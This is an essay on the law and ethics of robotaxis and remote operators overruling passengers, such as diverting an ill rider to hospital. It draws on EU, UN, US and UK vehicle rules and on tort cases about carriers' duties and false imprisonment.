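European law on driverless vehicles gives passengers some powers. As adopted, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a way for occupants to request a safe stop and to get out in an emergency once the car has stopped. If the company's safety plan relies on a remote operator, occupants must also be able to call that person, who must be able to see into the cabin and open powered doors. The EU has since amended the regulation. It has covered few passengers because the scheme allowed at most 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year, according to a later EU regulation.

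The 2022 text also requires the car to give the highest priority to protecting human life. This requirement applies to the driving task, which the regulation defines as steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, and which expressly excludes choosing a destination. It therefore governs how the car drives the woman home but does not require the car to take her to hospital, though a hard paternalist might read it that way.

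If a passenger orders the car to speed, the car must still obey speed limits and traffic rules, and it may not treat the lives of people outside it as less important than those of the people inside.

The regulation allows a remote operator to change the itinerary or the stopping points "for the users" but not to drive the car. It does not specify whether the users have to agree. A company could therefore get approval for a car that a remote operator can redirect to a hospital, but the operator would still need separate legal authority to redirect a passenger who had refused.

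Any occupant may request a stop, whoever booked the ride. The woman's companion can therefore request one even when she wants to reach the hospital. Once the car has stopped at an occupant's request, it may move off only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the reason for stopping has gone. If two passengers are arguing, the operator will probably have to settle the argument, and the regulation contains no guidance on how to do so.

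The UN has drafted similar international rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved them in June, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists them as Regulation 185. They are not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth do. It could therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

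Under the new rules, passengers in a vehicle with no driver's seat must at least be able to request a stop, according to All About Industries' *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*. That would protect a passenger who wants to get out, but not one who wants to be driven home. The drafters also put off remote assistance, which a GRVA working group lists among the matters the first version does not address. The regulation therefore says little about the remote assistant, the person most likely to decide whether to overrule the passenger.

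Regulation 185 would not automatically apply to American robotaxis. The United States belongs to a different agreement, for which the UN forum has prepared a parallel text. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked for public comments on that text and explained that each country then starts its own adoption process and can decide not to adopt the text.

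### The American "kill switch"

The United States already has a law that would make cars overrule some drivers. Section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure act orders NHTSA to require new cars to have technology that passively detects an impaired driver, without requiring a breath into a tube, and then prevents or limits driving. Critics call it the "kill switch" law.

No car has to have the technology yet. NHTSA missed its 2024 deadline and explained why to Congress in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024). It sent Congress another report in February 2026. Around that time, Carscoops (2026) reported that the agency did not consider the technology ready, partly because it could strand sober drivers. CBT News' *Controversial kill switch mandate lives on* reports that no product on sale meets the law's standard and that NHTSA has no timeline for a final rule. Kelley Blue Book's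 *NHTSA's New 'Kill Switch' Law Approaches Key Deadline* (2026) expected the law to take effect in late 2026 or early 2027, which seems optimistic given that no product qualifies.

Supporters of the law point to the number of deaths from drunk driving. *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2023), a fact sheet from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, puts them at 1,000 a month in the United States, with another 25,000 people injured. Many of the dead are drunk drivers themselves, but enough are passengers, pedestrians and people in other cars that supporters can use the harm principle to justify stopping a drunk driver, without relying on paternalism.

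Opponents say the technology would monitor every driver to catch a few. An opinion piece from Blaze Media (2025) complains that it treats people as guilty until proven innocent and puts "nannies in our cars". According to Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan* (2026), critics also fear false alarms and cars that won't move in an emergency. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against cutting off money for the rule, while a bill to repeal the law remained in committee.

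CarPro's *The Truth About the Proposed Vehicle Kill Switch* says the law does not authorise the government to act on a car remotely, so the nickname "kill switch" is misleading if it suggests that an official can. But this does not answer the worry about false alarms, because a sober woman whose car will not start is stranded even if a sensor made the decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that Americans start their cars 500 million times a day and the detector wrongly stops one sober driver in every 100,000 starts. It would stop 5,000 sober drivers a day, including some trying to get to a hospital.

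A car that refuses to start could reduce that harm by offering the driver a choice, such as calling an ambulance or ordering a robotaxi. A robotaxi is the best alternative for a driver who really is drunk, because she endangers nobody when she isn't driving. Since the danger to others is what justifies stopping a drunk driver, detecting alcohol in a robotaxi passenger would not justify overruling her, though it might be a reason to check whether she understands a warning about her health.

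### Texas and Britain

EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will require robotaxi companies to have licences and emergency response plans, after robotaxis got in the way of first responders. Better plans should help crews reach an unconscious passenger sooner. It would also be sensible for a company's plan to state what its assistants do when a conscious passenger refuses an ambulance, though that problem did not prompt the rules.

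Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals more directly with passengers. It provides for licensed operators to run cars with nobody in charge on board, and makes an operator generally responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. A passenger's chest pain is surely such a problem. The Act also creates permits for driverless passenger services, and permit holders must publish reports on how they safeguard passengers and meet the needs of older and disabled people. None of these provisions covers what an operator should do if a passenger refuses help. Still, regulators could use the reports to find out how often companies overrule passengers and what happens to those passengers afterwards.

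### The duty to help and the duty to let go

Private law, which lets people sue each other for harm, puts conflicting pressures on a robotaxi company. American courts have long required common carriers, businesses that offer to carry the public, to help passengers who fall ill. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, describes a duty to give first aid once the carrier knows or has reason to know that a passenger is ill, and to look after her until others can. The carrier only has to do what is reasonable, so calling an ambulance would often be enough.

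Because the duty depends on what the company knows or ought to know, a company that monitors its cabins closely takes on more duties than one that rarely checks them. A lawyer might therefore advise against installing a breathing sensor that could save passengers' lives. Lawmakers could remove that incentive by requiring the sensor, or by protecting companies from liability if they respond to it reasonably.

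The opposing concern is false imprisonment, which means intentionally confining someone without lawful authority, and it doesn't require locked doors. In 1912, Maine's highest court heard the case of a woman who was living on a religious leader's yacht and wanted to leave his sect. Nobody tied her up, but he refused her a boat to go ashore for good, and the court held that this was imprisonment. A passenger in a car going 40 mph is in a similar position even if the doors are unlocked.

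An English case from 1915 gives companies a partial defence. A miner stopped work early and demanded to go back to the surface. His employers made him wait about 20 minutes after the lift was free, and the House of Lords decided that they had not imprisoned him, because he had gone down on the understanding that they would bring him up at the end of his shift. A robotaxi company could argue that its passenger agreed to stay in the car until it found a safe place to stop. It would struggle more to argue that she had agreed to be taken to a hospital she never asked for. A clause in the app's terms might help in court, but she has probably never read it, and she has just told the assistant that she does not agree.

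Meaning to save someone's life is not much of a legal defence for overruling them either. In 1990 Catherine Shine went to a Boston hospital with a severe asthma attack and did not want a breathing tube. When she tried to leave, staff restrained her and put the tube in. This left her terrified of hospitals. Two years later she had another attack, refused to go to hospital until it was too late, and died. In 1999 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that a doctor may not override a competent patient's refusal, even in a life-threatening emergency.

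A hard paternalist could reply that the tube may have saved Shine's life in 1990. But her case also shows that the benefit of overruling someone can be lost later if that person then avoids the people who could help. We can't tell from one case how many robotaxi passengers would react as she did.

No published court decision seems to have applied the carrier's duty or false imprisonment to a driverless car. Judges would first have to decide whether a robotaxi company counts as a common carrier. In an imprisonment case, they would also have to find that somebody intended the confinement. A malfunction that traps a passenger is not intentional, though the company may still be liable for carelessness. Intent is easy to find if the company wrote a rule that keeps the car going to the hospital over a passenger's objections, even if the people who wrote the rule had never heard of her.

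The two risks also differ in size. A bereaved family could sue for a very large sum, while a woman who lost half an hour might recover little. Fear of lawsuits could therefore push a company towards overruling her even where it has no legal right to.

### What the companies let riders do

According to Waymo's published help pages, riders can change the destination or end the trip. The pages list no exception for riders who are unwell, so a woman with chest pain on her way to the hospital could presumably redirect the car to her home.

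It is less clear what happens once she tells the staff about the pain, since Waymo's safety plan mentions calling 911 but not hospital trips. No robotaxi company appears to state publicly whether it will divert a conscious rider who objects, perhaps because the case seems rare or because lawyers prefer not to commit the company. A passenger who feels ill therefore has to guess what will happen if she says so. A short sentence in the app would tell her, and companies that want people to report symptoms have more to gain than to lose by adding one.

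### Whether a remote human settles it

The obvious solution is to let a person decide. A remote assistant can ask the woman what she wants, notice that she sounds frightened and bring a nurse into the call. The woman can also give reasons the assistant may not have thought of, which she couldn't do with a fixed rule.

In its discussion of unavoidable crashes, the German commission made two objections to a programmer deciding beforehand whether someone in the car should die. The programmer has to judge in general terms, without knowing the particular situation, and even a correct decision is an outsider's decision about somebody else's life. A remote assistant is a good answer to the first objection because he can find out about the woman in the car, but the second still applies, since he is as much an outsider as the programmer.

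Being human does not give the assistant authority over the passenger. A taxi driver is human too, and few people think he may drive a protesting adult to hospital because he is worried about her. If the assistant may overrule the passenger, the justification has to be one of the arguments about her good, her capacity or the danger to others.

In practice, the assistant may not decide much. When a man attacked Doug Fulop's Waymo, support staff answered the call, but under the company's rule the car stayed where it was. An assistant who follows a script to divert the car for chest pain is carrying out a decision that managers made months earlier. The drawback of giving assistants more discretion is that two women who give the same answers could end up in different places depending on who picked up the phone.

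The software also has to do something until the assistant answers. Waymo typically answers riders' calls within 60 seconds, and at 30 mph a car covers half a mile in that time, which may take it past the turning for the hospital. If the connection drops, the wait could be longer. Somebody has to choose in advance whether the car carries on, slows down or pulls over, so the company cannot leave the whole decision to the human assistant.

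It would be better for the assistant to find out what the passenger wants and whether she is able to decide, and for the company's policy to be open to outside criticism. He would check that she has understood the warning, and he must then follow her instruction unless he has a stated reason not to, such as signs of confusion. A hard paternalist could use the same arrangement with a longer list of reasons. Passengers and regulators could read and dispute either list.

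They would also need to know what happened on each ride. The EU's 2022 regulation requires the car to record every input from a remote operator, with the time and position, but its list of events has no separate entry for a passenger's requests or refusals. An investigator might learn that the assistant changed the route at 11:42 p.m. but find no record that the woman had refused.
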